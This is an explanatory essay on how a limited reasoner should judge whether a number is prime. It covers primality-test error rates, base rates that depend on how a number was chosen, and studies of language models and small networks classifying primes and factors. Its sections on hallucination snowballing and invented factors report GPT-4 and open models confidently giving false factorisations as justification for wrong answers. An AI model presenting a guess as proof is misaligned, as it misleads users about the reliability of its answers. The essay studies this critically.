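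A pass does not quite prove that a number is prime. The composite number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with b = 2, and the Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561, pass with every b that shares no factor with them. Lichtman and Pomerance (2016), in *Improved error bounds for the Fermat primality test on random inputs*, asked how often a randomly chosen odd number that passes with one random b is composite. Using random sampling, they estimate about 1.5 in a million near 10¹², and they expect such estimates to be right to within a factor of ten. A pass therefore raises the target to about 99.9998%. They could prove only that the share is at most 43% for odd numbers up to 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹². The provable limit shrinks as the numbers grow, and John D. Cook, who writes about applied mathematics, gives a limit of about 4 in a million for numbers of 256 binary digits.

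The Miller–Rabin test is a stricter version. It writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × t with t odd, computes the residue of bᵗ and squares it repeatedly. If n is prime, either the first residue is 1 or one of the first s residues is n − 1. An odd composite passes for fewer than a quarter of the possible values of b. Lichtman and Pomerance warn that this doesn't mean a number that passes has less than a one-in-four chance of being composite, because that chance also depends on how common primes are. About 72 in every 1,000 odd numbers near 10¹² are prime. If the other 928 each passed a quarter of the time, 232 composites would pass along with the 72 primes, and a number that passed would have only a 24% chance of being prime. In practice, composites pass far less often than this. Even in the worst case, each further pass with a new random b multiplies the odds that n is prime by four, and ten passes bring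 the target probability above 99.99%.

These figures assume perfect arithmetic. Cook observes that when the calculated chance of error is as low as 1 in 10⁵⁰, a wrong answer is more likely to come from a software bug or a hardware fault. A language model that writes out 39 squarings is much more likely to make a mistake. A slip almost always produces a residue other than 1, which makes a prime look composite. Suppose a model slips in one run out of five and starts with a probability of 18.9% that the number is prime. After a failed test, the right probability is about 4%, not 0. A pass is still very strong evidence that the number is prime.

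In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the AKS test, which always determines correctly whether a number is prime. It uses a version of Fermat's rule for polynomials that no composite number satisfies, and its running time is polynomial in the number of digits. If a model has enough compute to run AKS, the right probability is either 0 or 1.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

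The Riemann hypothesis, which logical-uncertainty theorists used as an example of an open conjecture in 2016, is now a theorem. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the function in Riemann's original statement. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof of the original hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that checks of all five theorems, including the generalised ones, finished without errors. A rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November, also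 passed. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reports that OpenAI had published a proof of a weaker statement in early October.

The theorem guarantees that the integral estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. The usual form of the limit is √x ln(x)/(8π). *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* by plusbeauxjours works through the case of one million. There are 78,498 primes up to that point, the estimate is off by 130, and the limit allows an error of 550. At 10¹⁰⁰, the limit is tight enough to fix the share of primes to more than 40 significant digits.

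The proof does not visibly change the target for any practical test. Computers had already counted the primes up to 10¹² exactly. For larger numbers, Lichtman and Pomerance in 2016 could use proven error limits for a closely related count, which were of square-root size up to 10¹⁹ and a relative error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ beyond that. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the generalised hypothesis gives similar guarantees for primes sorted by remainder. Primes ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9 are therefore almost equally common in the long run, and the 9.0% target applies to all four endings. Neither theorem determines whether a particular number is prime, and Key Material concludes that the proof changes nothing for cryptography.

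The generalised theorem does prove that one primality test is always correct. Gary Miller's original version of the Miller–Rabin test uses no randomness. It tries every b below a fixed limit, which PrimePages' *Miller's test* gives as 2(ln n)², or about 1,527 for the example. Until November 2026, the claim that a number passing all these rounds is prime depended on the generalised hypothesis, and plusbeauxjours notes that the original hypothesis would not have been enough. For twelve-digit numbers, mathematicians already had a better test, since computer searches had shown that the five bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 are enough. Miller's test matters more for numbers far beyond the range of such searches, where it runs faster than AKS.

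### How the number was chosen

All of these targets assume a randomly drawn number. Cook's example shows that a number's source can matter more than its size. The probability that a 200-digit number is prime is about 1 in 460 for someone who knows only its length, but zero for the person who secretly made it by multiplying two 100-digit numbers. This is Savage's problem of choosing the group of similar claims, and here the group depends on how the number was chosen as well as on its digits.

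For example, a quiz writer who wants equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers will make half of the numbers prime. A reasoner who knows this should start at 50%, however long the number is.

Simple patterns help more or less depending on how the writer chose the composites, which make up half the quiz. If the writer picked them at random, about 38% end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, while all of the primes do. A last digit of 9 then raises the target probability from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.38), or about 73%. If the writer made each composite by multiplying two large primes, every number in the quiz ends in one of these digits and none is divisible by 3 or 7. Checking the last digit or dividing by 3 or 7 therefore gives no information, and the target stays at 50%.

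Someone who doesn't know where a number came from has to average over the possibilities. Suppose they think the number is equally likely to be a random one near 10¹² or to come from a quiz that mixes primes with random composites. The right probability is then 27% before they look at the digits and 49% after they see that the last digit is 9. A model that answers 40% when asked, without context, whether 999,985,999,949 is prime may therefore have reasoned well, even though 40% is eleven times the base rate of 1/ln(N).

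A tester can remove the ambiguity by telling the model how the number was drawn, for example "I drew this number at random, with equal probability, from all twelve-digit numbers", and then drawing it that way. A tester who first discards multiples of small primes should say so too. The tester can also check whether the model uses base rates by changing the description. If the tester truthfully says that the number comes from a list in which half of the numbers are prime, a model that uses base rates should raise its credence, even though the digits are the same.

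The table gives the target probabilities for 999,985,999,949 under three descriptions. Under the description in the last column, each composite in the quiz is a product of two primes above 100,000. A prime of about the same size would have the same targets down to the row for division up to 100,000. Under a random draw, its target would then rise to about 99.9998% after one Fermat round and to 100% after a full test.

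| What the reasoner has checked | Random number near 10¹² | Quiz: half primes, random composites | Quiz: half primes, hard composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 3.6% | 50% | 50% |
| Last digit | 9.0% | 72.6% | 50% |
| Last digit and division by 3 | 13.6% | 80.7% | 50% |
| All primes up to 13 | 18.9% | 86.1% | 50% |
| All primes up to 100 | 30.1% | 92.0% | 50% |
| All primes up to 100,000 | 74.8% | 98.8% | 50% |
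| One Fermat round with b = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Miller's full test or AKS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

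## Asking language models whether a number is prime

Since at least 2023, researchers have asked language models whether numbers are prime, but they have nearly always asked for a yes or no. Comparing these answers with a target probability takes some extra arithmetic, and the scores depend heavily on which numbers the researchers chose.

### The GPT-4 drift study

The best-known test set out to measure something else, namely whether OpenAI's models change over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Half were prime, and the prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In June, GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but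 the two parts it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, make 98.7%, which also fits the accuracy.)

The first version of the study tested only primes, which made the change look more dramatic. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. On such a set, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore tested 500 composites for AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that later training with fewer primes and more composites might have flipped the default answer.

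The revised study only partly supports them. A model that called every number prime would have scored 50% on the balanced set, but the March version scored 84.0%. If it again labelled 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must also have labelled about 70% of the composites correctly.

The more visible change was that GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning by June, although the prompt asked for it. Its replies averaged 638 characters in March and 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three-quarters of the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% came from the loss of written reasoning. In March, GPT-3.5 answered "No" when asked whether 17,077 was prime, then wrote out steps that correctly concluded it was, and the scoring counted the "No". By June it put the steps first.

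### What a yes-or-no score can show

The figures here are calculations, not results from the study. There are 2,262 primes up to 20,000 and 168 up to 1,000, which leaves 2,094 primes among the 19,001 whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, or 11.0%. Someone who knows only the range does best by answering "composite", which is right for 89.0% of numbers drawn at random from it. On a set that is half prime, the same answer is right half the time.

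A rule that uses only the last digit, answering "prime" for numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, does far better on the balanced set. The range contains 7,600 such numbers, which include all 2,094 primes and 5,506 of the 16,907 composites. The rule is therefore right about every prime and wrong about 5,506/16,907 = 32.6% of the composites, so its expected score is (100% + 67.4%)/2 = 83.7%.

| Rule | Random numbers from the range | Half primes, half composites | Primes only |
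|---|---|---|---|
| Always "composite" | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "prime" | 11.0% | 50% | 100% |
| "Prime" if the number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 71.0% | 83.7% | 100% |
| The same, unless 3 or 7 divides it | 88.2% | 93.3% | 100% |

The last-digit rule scores almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March when it showed its working. GPT-4 may have relied on the last digit, and some of the replies that Chen and colleagues print are consistent with this, although the similar scores don't prove it. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, which are divisible by 2 and 5. In one reply about 19,997, it listed 33 primes and asserted that none of them divides the number, without showing any divisions. It also wrote that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323. But another reply about 19,997 checked each prime in turn, and seven of eight randomly sampled replies reached the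 right conclusion.

The direct answers are harder to interpret. GPT-4's score of 59.6% when it answered at once is far below 83.7%, but this doesn't show that it ignored the last digit, because a reasoner can use the last digit properly and still score 50%. If the reasoner assumes that the numbers are drawn at random from the range, its credence in "prime" for a number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 should be 2,094/7,600 = 27.6%, so its best answer is still "composite". If 3 doesn't divide the number, the credence rises to 41.3%, and if 7 doesn't either, to 48.2%. Ruling out 11 as well raises it to 53.0%, and the best answer switches to "prime". On a set of primes, that one extra division would raise the reasoner's score from 0% to 100%, although its credence would rise by only about five percentage points.

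### An answer first and a factor afterwards

Chen and colleagues took their primes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, questions such as "Is 10733 a prime number?" about 500 primes. GPT-4 answered 374 incorrectly and ChatGPT 339. Across this task and two others, about 96% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of ChatGPT's began with the token "Yes" or "No". After a wrong answer, the models gave an explanation. For example, GPT-4 said that 10,733 is not prime and factored it as 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731.

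Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked whether 10,733 is divisible by 3. GPT-4 answered "No". It rejected its own factors for 346 of the 374 primes it had got wrong, while ChatGPT did so for 125 of 339. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. Once the model has answered "No" to whether a number is prime, a factorisation is the natural continuation, so the model produces one even if it would reject the same factors in a separate question.

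They take the rejections as a sign that the model could tell its factors were false. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every number in the set is prime, so "No" was the correct answer to every follow-up question. A model that tends to answer "No" would also have rejected the factors, and GPT-4 had just answered "No" for about three-quarters of the primes. Asking about some true factors of composite numbers would have distinguished an ability to recognize false factors from a tendency to answer "No".

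The opening "No" is defensible for a reasoner with limited computation. Someone who had ruled out only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors of a random number from this range would put the chance that it is prime at 48% and, if forced to choose, say "No". The invented factorisation is harder to defend, because it presents a guess with a 52% chance of being right as a proof.

GPT-4 answered "Yes" for 126 of the 500 primes and "No" for the other 374. This split is odd, because all 500 pass every test for small factors, and a reasoner who relied on such tests would give each nearly the same credence, with a small adjustment for size. If GPT-4's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" had been nearly equal, random sampling would have moved the number of errors towards 250. But it made 377 errors at a temperature of 0.9, so many of those probabilities must have been far from equal. Either GPT-4 had memorised some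 of the primes or its answers depended on features of the digits that don't bear on whether a number is prime.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced GPT-4's errors from 374 to 37 and ChatGPT's from 339 to 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of steps a transformer can carry out before its first token. They accept that this argument applies only to numbers above a certain size. A model could also memorise all 2,094 primes in the range, so five-digit numbers are a poor test of whether it has too few steps to compute the answer.

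Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, looked for the source of the invented factors. They gave prime numbers to two open models, OLMo-7B and Llama-70B, and told them to answer yes or no first and then, if no, to give the factorisation. For the prime 10,463, the reply was 103 × 101, which is 10,403. The false factors share digits with the number in the question. They then searched for the parts of the prompt that most reliably reproduced the same false factors when other text replaced the rest. For 10,463, these were the tokens "104", "63" and "prime".

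The model answered 103 × 101 again when given a nonsensical sentence about a "magnificent 10463 prime number" that "landed unexpectedly". When the digits appeared at the end of 10310463, it answered 103 × 100101. That product is also wrong, and the model missed a much easier factor, 9, which divides 10310463 because the number's digits add up to 18.

Sun and colleagues kept half of the tokens in each prime prompt they analysed and filled the gaps in four different ways. Across all these prompts, Llama-70B gave the same invented factors 70.4% of the time, and OLMo-7B did so 29.4% of the time. These rates overstate how common the effect is, because they had picked the 100 questions whose false answers recurred most often. The results are still strong evidence that, for such questions, the factors in the explanation come from a surface cue rather than an attempt at division.

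### Betting on a die with 1,024 sides

None of these tests asked for a probability. *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, a small, undated blog study by kosti, comes closer. The prompt offered two bets on one roll of a fair die with 1,024 sides. Bet A paid $50 if the die landed on a prime, and bet B paid another amount if it didn't. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and kosti varied bet B's payout to find where each model switched bets.

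There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the chance of a prime is 172/1,024 = 16.8%. The two bets are equally good when bet B pays $50 × 172/852 = $10.09. If a model instead switches bets when B pays b dollars, its choices imply a probability of b/(50 + b) that the number is prime.

Claude Sonnet 4 preferred bet B until the implied probability was about 0.0001, which corresponds to a payout of half a cent. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 erred in the other direction, betting as if primes were more common than they are. But when kosti asked for the probability directly, also without reasoning, all the models gave estimates close to the truth. When allowed to reason briefly, GPT-4o used the prime number theorem to get 1/ln(1,024), or 14.4%.

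The gap probably reflects the difficulty of the bets more than the models' credences. To choose correctly, a model must multiply each payout by a probability and compare the products before it writes its first token. Two simpler rules would produce errors like those that kosti found. If a model always takes the likelier outcome, it chooses bet B however little it pays, and its choices imply that primes are almost impossible. If it always takes the larger payout, it switches at $50, which implies that half of the numbers are prime. Models' decisions roughly matched their stated estimates in Barkan and colleagues' experiment with coding contracts, where the stakes were equal and the choice was simpler.

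The question about the die also covers a range of numbers. A model that answers 16% can recall or work out the base rate, but might still fail to use it when asked about one particular number.

### Famous primes and newer models

How well known a number is can matter more than its size when a language model judges whether it is prime. Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, gave five chatbots a test of 100 problems around New Year 2025, including 25 numbers to classify as prime or not. He let them show their working and ran the test three times. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did clearly better than the other four on the prime questions. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini did no better than Gemini 1.5, Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot, which didn't have a reasoning mode.

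The chatbots' most common mistakes were on large primes, but they recognised Mersenne primes (primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1) of any size. They also often accepted composites of the same form, such as 2²⁹ − 1, which is 233 × 1,103 × 2,089. Rahman calls these composites "lookalikes".

Calling 2²⁷ − 1 prime is a plain error, because 2ⁿ − 1 can be prime only if n is prime, and 27 is not. Calling 2²⁹ − 1 prime is also wrong but more excusable, because 29 is prime, and eight of the twelve prime exponents up to 37 give a Mersenne prime. Someone who knew only this should put the chance that 2²⁹ − 1 is prime at about two-thirds and answer "prime". A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish that person from someone who is certain because the number looks famous.

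The choice of large numbers creates a similar difficulty. Rahman copied some long primes from Wikipedia, and the four longest numbers on the list, with 17 to 54 digits, are all prime. The longest ends in 7. Fewer than 1% of random numbers about that large are prime, and about 2% of those ending in 7 are. A chatbot that called the longest number composite scored zero on it, although that would be the best answer for a random number of that size. The list also has only 25 numbers, so each answer counts for four percentage points.

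Later studies mostly test other problems. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 that June, but only on a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The closest result for 2026 models is a case in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, in which a model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality and multiplied candidates until one product matched. A current model that can compute at length before answering can therefore test primality as a routine step in a longer search.

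Models have also become better at the underlying arithmetic. sanand0's *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 made no mistakes in 35 multiplications each, up to nine digits by nine. The check didn't include primes, and it doesn't separate direct answers from those reached through written-out reasoning.

Almost no published work has examined models' graded credences about whether large numbers are prime. The existing experiments test yes-or-no answers about small numbers or estimates of the share of primes in a range, so they don't show whether a current model that must answer immediately would give a credence nearer to 4%, 9% or 50% that a twelve-digit number ending in 9 is prime.

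### A test with a target for every group

An experimenter could test models on numbers drawn at random from all twelve-digit numbers. The prompt should explain how the number was drawn and ask for the probability, as a percentage, that it is prime. The model's reasoning and tools should be switched off. A program can then factor each number and group the numbers by their factors. A draw of 20,000 yields about 740 primes and roughly 200 products of two primes that are both above 100,000, so even the rarer groups are large enough to analyze.

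The table gives the credences of three reasoners who differ only in what they check. The first knows only that 3.7% of twelve-digit numbers are prime. The second also reads the last digit. The third also divides by 3 and by 7, and its credences are the target for a model limited to those checks. The last row gives each reasoner's average log loss over all the numbers drawn, including composites outside the groups shown.

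| Group | Base rate only | Base rate and last digit | Last digit and division by 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, or ending in 5 | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, divisible by 3 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, divisible by 7 but not 3 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Products of two primes above 100,000 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Primes | 3.7% | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Average log loss | 0.159 | 0.124 | 0.102 |

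All three would answer "composite" to every question and be right 96.3% of the time, so a yes-or-no version couldn't tell them apart. Comparing a model's percentages across the groups shows which checks it made. If its credence that a number is prime drops for even numbers but not for multiples of 3, it checks only the last digit. If its credence drops for multiples of 3 but not of 7, it may be adding up the digits, a shortcut that doesn't work for 7.

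A model should give primes and products of two large primes the same credence, because no check within the budget separates them. One such product is 999,985,999,949, whose targets appear in the previous section. A model that rates the primes higher on average has either done more computation than the budget allows or memorized some of them. A model that gives both groups 60% overestimates how common primes are, even though its answers about the primes alone would look good.

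Surface cues would produce differences within a group. The experimenter can look for them by removing the commas, writing the number in words or adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt. Different spellings also split a number into different tokens, which has its own effects. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest comparing numbers that pass all three checks by whether they contain a sequence of digits such as 103. Both sets should get the same average credence. If the numbers with the sequence get less, the model may be mistaking those digits for a factor.

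To test whether a model uses base rates, the experimenter can repeat the questions with a list that is half primes and half random composites, and tell the model so. For a number that passes the last-digit check and isn't divisible by 3 or 7, the target probability then rises from 16.3% to 83.4%. A model that responds only to how the digits look would give about the same answers as before.

Famous primes need a separate list, since a random draw almost never produces one. Suitable examples are 999,999,999,989, the largest prime below 10¹², and 200,560,490,131, which is one more than the product of all primes up to 31. The experimenter adds ordinary primes of the same length, and composites with no factor below 100, until half the list is prime, and describes the list in those terms. The composites should include 137,438,953,471, which is a lookalike in Rahman's sense because it equals 2³⁷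 − 1, but factors as 223 × 616,318,177.

A reasoner who recognises none of the numbers on this list and can divide only by small primes should give each a 50% probability of being prime. A model that remembers a famous prime can justifiably give it a probability close to 100%, because recall is as legitimate a use of its limited computation as division. The composite lookalike, 2³⁷ − 1, tests whether the model remembers the particular number or reacts to its form. A model that knows about Mersenne numbers would give it a low probability, while one that has only learned to associate the form with primes would rate it as highly as the famous ones. The experimenter should present the number both as 2³⁷ − 1 and in plain digits, because the form is obvious only in the first.

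## What small networks learn about factors and primes

Nobody outside the company that trained a large language model knows which numbers its training text described as prime. With a small network trained from scratch, the experimenter generates every example, chooses how to write the numbers and can test on numbers the network has never seen. If the network then beats the base rate, it must have learned a pattern from training on prediction alone, and the experimenter can often work out which one. Failure is harder to interpret, because longer training or a different network might have succeeded.

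### Common divisors from the last digits

The method comes from *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023), which trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. Each example was a random pair of numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base, with the correct answer. In base 10, the network was right on 84.7% of new pairs. Always answering 1 would have been right on 60.8%, the chance that two random numbers share no factor greater than 1.

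Charton found that the network had learned a list of divisors, each made by multiplying one of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 by one of 1, 5 and 25. It output the largest one that divides both numbers, so it gave 5 when the correct answer was 15, and 1 when the correct answer was 7. The last digits of a decimal number show whether it is divisible by powers of 2 and 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. In base 30, where the last digits also show factors of 3, accuracy rose to 94.7%. In base 31, which is prime, it was only 61.3%. Size made almost no difference. In base 30, a network with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

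Answering 1 when the greatest common divisor is 7 is wrong, but it is the best guess for a network that can only check for the factors 2 and 5. Among pairs that share neither, 84% have no common factor other than 1. The network in effect gave the most common answer for the smallest group of pairs it could identify.

The networks learned other divisors late or never. In base 1000, the network had learned only products of 2s and 5s after 84 rounds of 300,000 examples, and then seemed to learn nothing more for about 100 rounds. Its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 then jumped from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds. When Charton made short numbers as common in training as long ones, the base-10 network learned 48 of the divisors up to 100 instead of 13.

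### Squarefree numbers from residues

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, applied the method to the harder question of whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. No known way to decide this is much faster than factoring the number. Of all numbers, 6/π², or 60.79%, are squarefree, so always answering "squarefree" is right that often.

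A network that sees the number itself can do much better by learning to spot multiples of 4, 9 and 25, which is enough for about 96.7% accuracy. To test whether a network could find anything else, Lowry-Duda replaced each number with its remainders when divided by the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For 25, the list begins 1, 1, 0. The remainders determine the number, but none of them directly shows whether it is divisible by 4, since 4 and 6 both leave 0 when divided by 2.

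Lowry-Duda trained the network, a transformer with about ten million parameters, on 1.8 million random numbers up to 10¹³. It reached 70.64% after 200,000 examples, and further training didn't help.

Several further experiments suggest that the network was not reconstructing the number, even partly, from its residues. Similar networks could not determine whether a number was in the lower half of the range or compute its residue for 3 from the other residues, and they did poorly at computing its residue for 4. When Lowry-Duda instead supplied the residues for the next hundred primes, from 547 to 1223, the networks did no better than chance, although those residues also determine the number. With only the residues for 2 and 3, a network scored 70.1%. In a later talk, *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory*, Lowry-Duda (2026) reported that scrambling every residue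 except those for 2, 3 and 5 hardly affected the original network.

The explanation is that a number divisible by a square is usually divisible by a small one, and is therefore also a multiple of a small prime. The chance that a random number avoids all squares is the product of 1 − 1/p² over all primes p, which equals 6/π². An odd number can't be a multiple of 4, so the factor 1 − 1/4 drops out:

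P(squarefree, given odd) = (6/π²) / (3/4) = 8/π² = 0.811.

An even number is twice some number m, and it is squarefree only if m is both odd and squarefree. Half of all m are odd, so

P(squarefree, given even) = ½ × 8/π² = 4/π² = 0.405.

The best rule based on parity alone is to answer "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. It is right with probability ½ × 0.811 + ½ × 0.595 = 70.26%.

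The same reasoning gives the probabilities for a reasoner who also knows whether 3 divides the number:

| Group | Share of all numbers | Probability of being squarefree |
|---|---|---|
| Odd, not divisible by 3 | 1/3 | 91.2% |
| Odd, divisible by 3 | 1/6 | 60.8% |
| Even, not divisible by 3 | 1/3 | 45.6% |
| Even, divisible by 3 | 1/6 | 30.4% |

Checking whether a number is divisible by 3 changes every probability but moves none across 50%, so the yes-or-no score stays at 70.26%. Log loss improves from 0.580 to 0.543. Lowry-Duda calculated that using the first 25 primes raises the yes-or-no score only to 70.34%. The few numbers whose best answer changes are odd ones with several small factors, such as the odd multiples of 105, which are squarefree about 44% of the time.

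The published counts of correct answers cover 20,000 test numbers, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The network's 70.64% is therefore no evidence that it learned anything beyond parity. However, the network did not simply follow parity, which would correctly identify 67% of the squarefree numbers and 76% of the others. The network identified 78% and 59%. These figures closely fit a rule that answers "not squarefree" only for even numbers that also have an odd prime factor below about 60. Even numbers without such a factor are squarefree almost exactly half the time, so either answer is equally good for them. Two networks with the same probabilities could therefore answer differently on a large share of the numbers.

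Lowry-Duda also trained networks to predict the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers that aren't squarefree. For squarefree numbers, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Always answering 0 is right 39.2% of the time, and the best network scored 50.98%. But answering 0 for every multiple of 2 or 3 and +1 for everything else would score 51.5%. Whether the network answered +1 or −1 more often changed during training, with little effect on its score. When Lowry-Duda used only squarefree numbers, which leaves two possible answers, accuracy stayed near 50%. Networks that were given the numbers themselves scored nearly 70%, about the same as identifying every squarefree number correctly and guessing its sign at random (39.2% + 30.4% = 69.6%).

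### What has been proved about the Möbius function

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proved that some common training methods cannot learn the sign. The main theorem covers fully connected networks of any width and depth, trained by noisy gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error and adds a little random noise each time. The input is either a number's residues for the first d primes or its d digits in a prime base such as 2 or 3, with each value encoded as a point on a circle. If the number of training steps and the precision grow only polynomially in d, the chance that the network's squared error is meaningfully lower than that of a constant output of 0 shrinks faster than any power of 1/d.

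The proof uses a symmetry. When the inputs are residues, rotating the points around their circles amounts to adding a fixed number k to n, and the training method works equally well before and after the rotation. A method that could learn the Möbius function could therefore learn every shifted copy of it. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that the function has almost no correlation with any regular wave. Any single pattern the network might learn therefore matches very few of the shifted copies, and a short training run can't find enough patterns to cover them all. Pozdnyakov proved similar limits for kernel methods, which fit a linear formula to fixed features of the input, and for algorithms that learn only from approximate correlations.

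As Pozdnyakov noted they would be, these limits are stronger now that the generalised Riemann hypothesis has been proved. For kernel methods with residues, the known consequences of the hypothesis raise the minimum number of examples to roughly the square root of the largest number in the range.

The theorem doesn't rule out squarefree detection, because knowing that a number is squarefree doesn't reduce the squared error when +1 and −1 are still equally likely. The theorem applies only when d is large enough, and only to numbers up to the product of all the primes used. For the first 100 primes that product is about 10²¹⁹, while Lowry-Duda's numbers stopped at 10¹³. The theorem doesn't cover a transformer that learns its own encoding of the digits and trains as usual on small batches of examples. Pozdnyakov expects it to fail too but has no proof. Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic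 functions and learning theory*, showed that the function belongs to a class that is hard to learn from random samples, although a hard class can contain members that are easy to learn. Lowry-Duda has challenged others to train a model that tells +1 from −1 more than 51% of the time, using inputs that are quick to compute.

Pozdnyakov's methods also show that, for large numbers, knowing whether a few chosen sets of binary digits each contain an even or odd number of 1s gives no information about whether the number is prime, except by revealing the last digit. The same holds in other prime bases. Knowing whether the number is divisible by other small primes still helps, because the digit information doesn't reveal that.

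These limits concern training, not what a network can compute. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer whose parameters were set by hand to give the smallest prime factor of every number up to 99,999. The network combines the digits into one value and passes it to 65 units, one for each prime up to 316. Each unit responds only when its prime divides the number, and the network outputs the smallest prime whose unit responds. If no unit responds, the number is prime and the network outputs the number itself.

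### Can a network learn the primes?

Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *Machine learning of the prime distribution*, argue that machine learning can't find a pattern in the primes. They write the primes up to N as a string of N bits, with a 1 at each prime position, and estimate its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. They treat the roughly N/ln(N) primes as independent random draws that each carry about ln(N) units of information, which gives a total of about N, as much as the string itself. A string with no shorter description has no pattern to learn. The title of their earlier paper, *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023), states the conclusion.

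The primes up to 2ᴺ can be written as a string of 2ᴺ bits, each marking whether a number is prime. These bits are not independent draws, since a short program can print the whole string by crossing out multiples, given only N. Kolpakov and Rocke acknowledge that the independence assumption doesn't fully hold, and derive a bound of about N bits for the string's description. They conclude from this that primes are only "somewhat compressible", but the bound makes the description exponentially shorter than the string.

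Simple divisibility checks also improve a predictor's log loss. Kolpakov and Rocke's larger experiment used all numbers up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, of which 6.4% are prime. Giving every number a 6.4% chance of being prime results in a log loss of 0.238. Checking whether the number is odd lowers this to 0.192, and also checking whether it is divisible by 3, 5 or 7 lowers it to 0.136.

In the experiment, XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees, received each number's 24 binary digits. It labelled 32% of the numbers prime, and 6.9% of those were prime, barely more than the base rate. If it had labelled every odd number prime, 12.8% of those labels would have been correct. A decision tree can identify odd numbers in one step from the last binary digit, so the failure points to a fault in the experiment. Kolpakov and Rocke also report that the rate of correctly identified primes falls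 from 3.0% at 18 binary digits to 2.2% at 24, but they measure this rate as a share of all numbers. The share of primes correctly identified rises slightly, from 34% to 35%.

A low rate would not show that a network had learned nothing. A number in this range that is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 still has only a 28% chance of being prime, so the best answer is still "composite".

Dodgson, Joedhitya and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences*, tested an image network on the Ulam spiral, in which the whole numbers wind outwards on a square grid with the primes in white. They gave the network 30% of the pixels in a block and had it predict the whole block. Near 500 million, where 5.3% of numbers are prime, 19% of the pixels it marked as prime were prime, and it found 26% of the primes. They compared this only with random guesses in the right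 proportion. Marking every number without a factor of 2, 3 or 5 would be right about 20% of the time and find every prime.

They also found that networks trained on larger numbers had higher overall accuracy, and took this as a sign that larger numbers have more learnable order. However, the highest accuracy was about 91%, and marking every pixel composite would score at least 94%.

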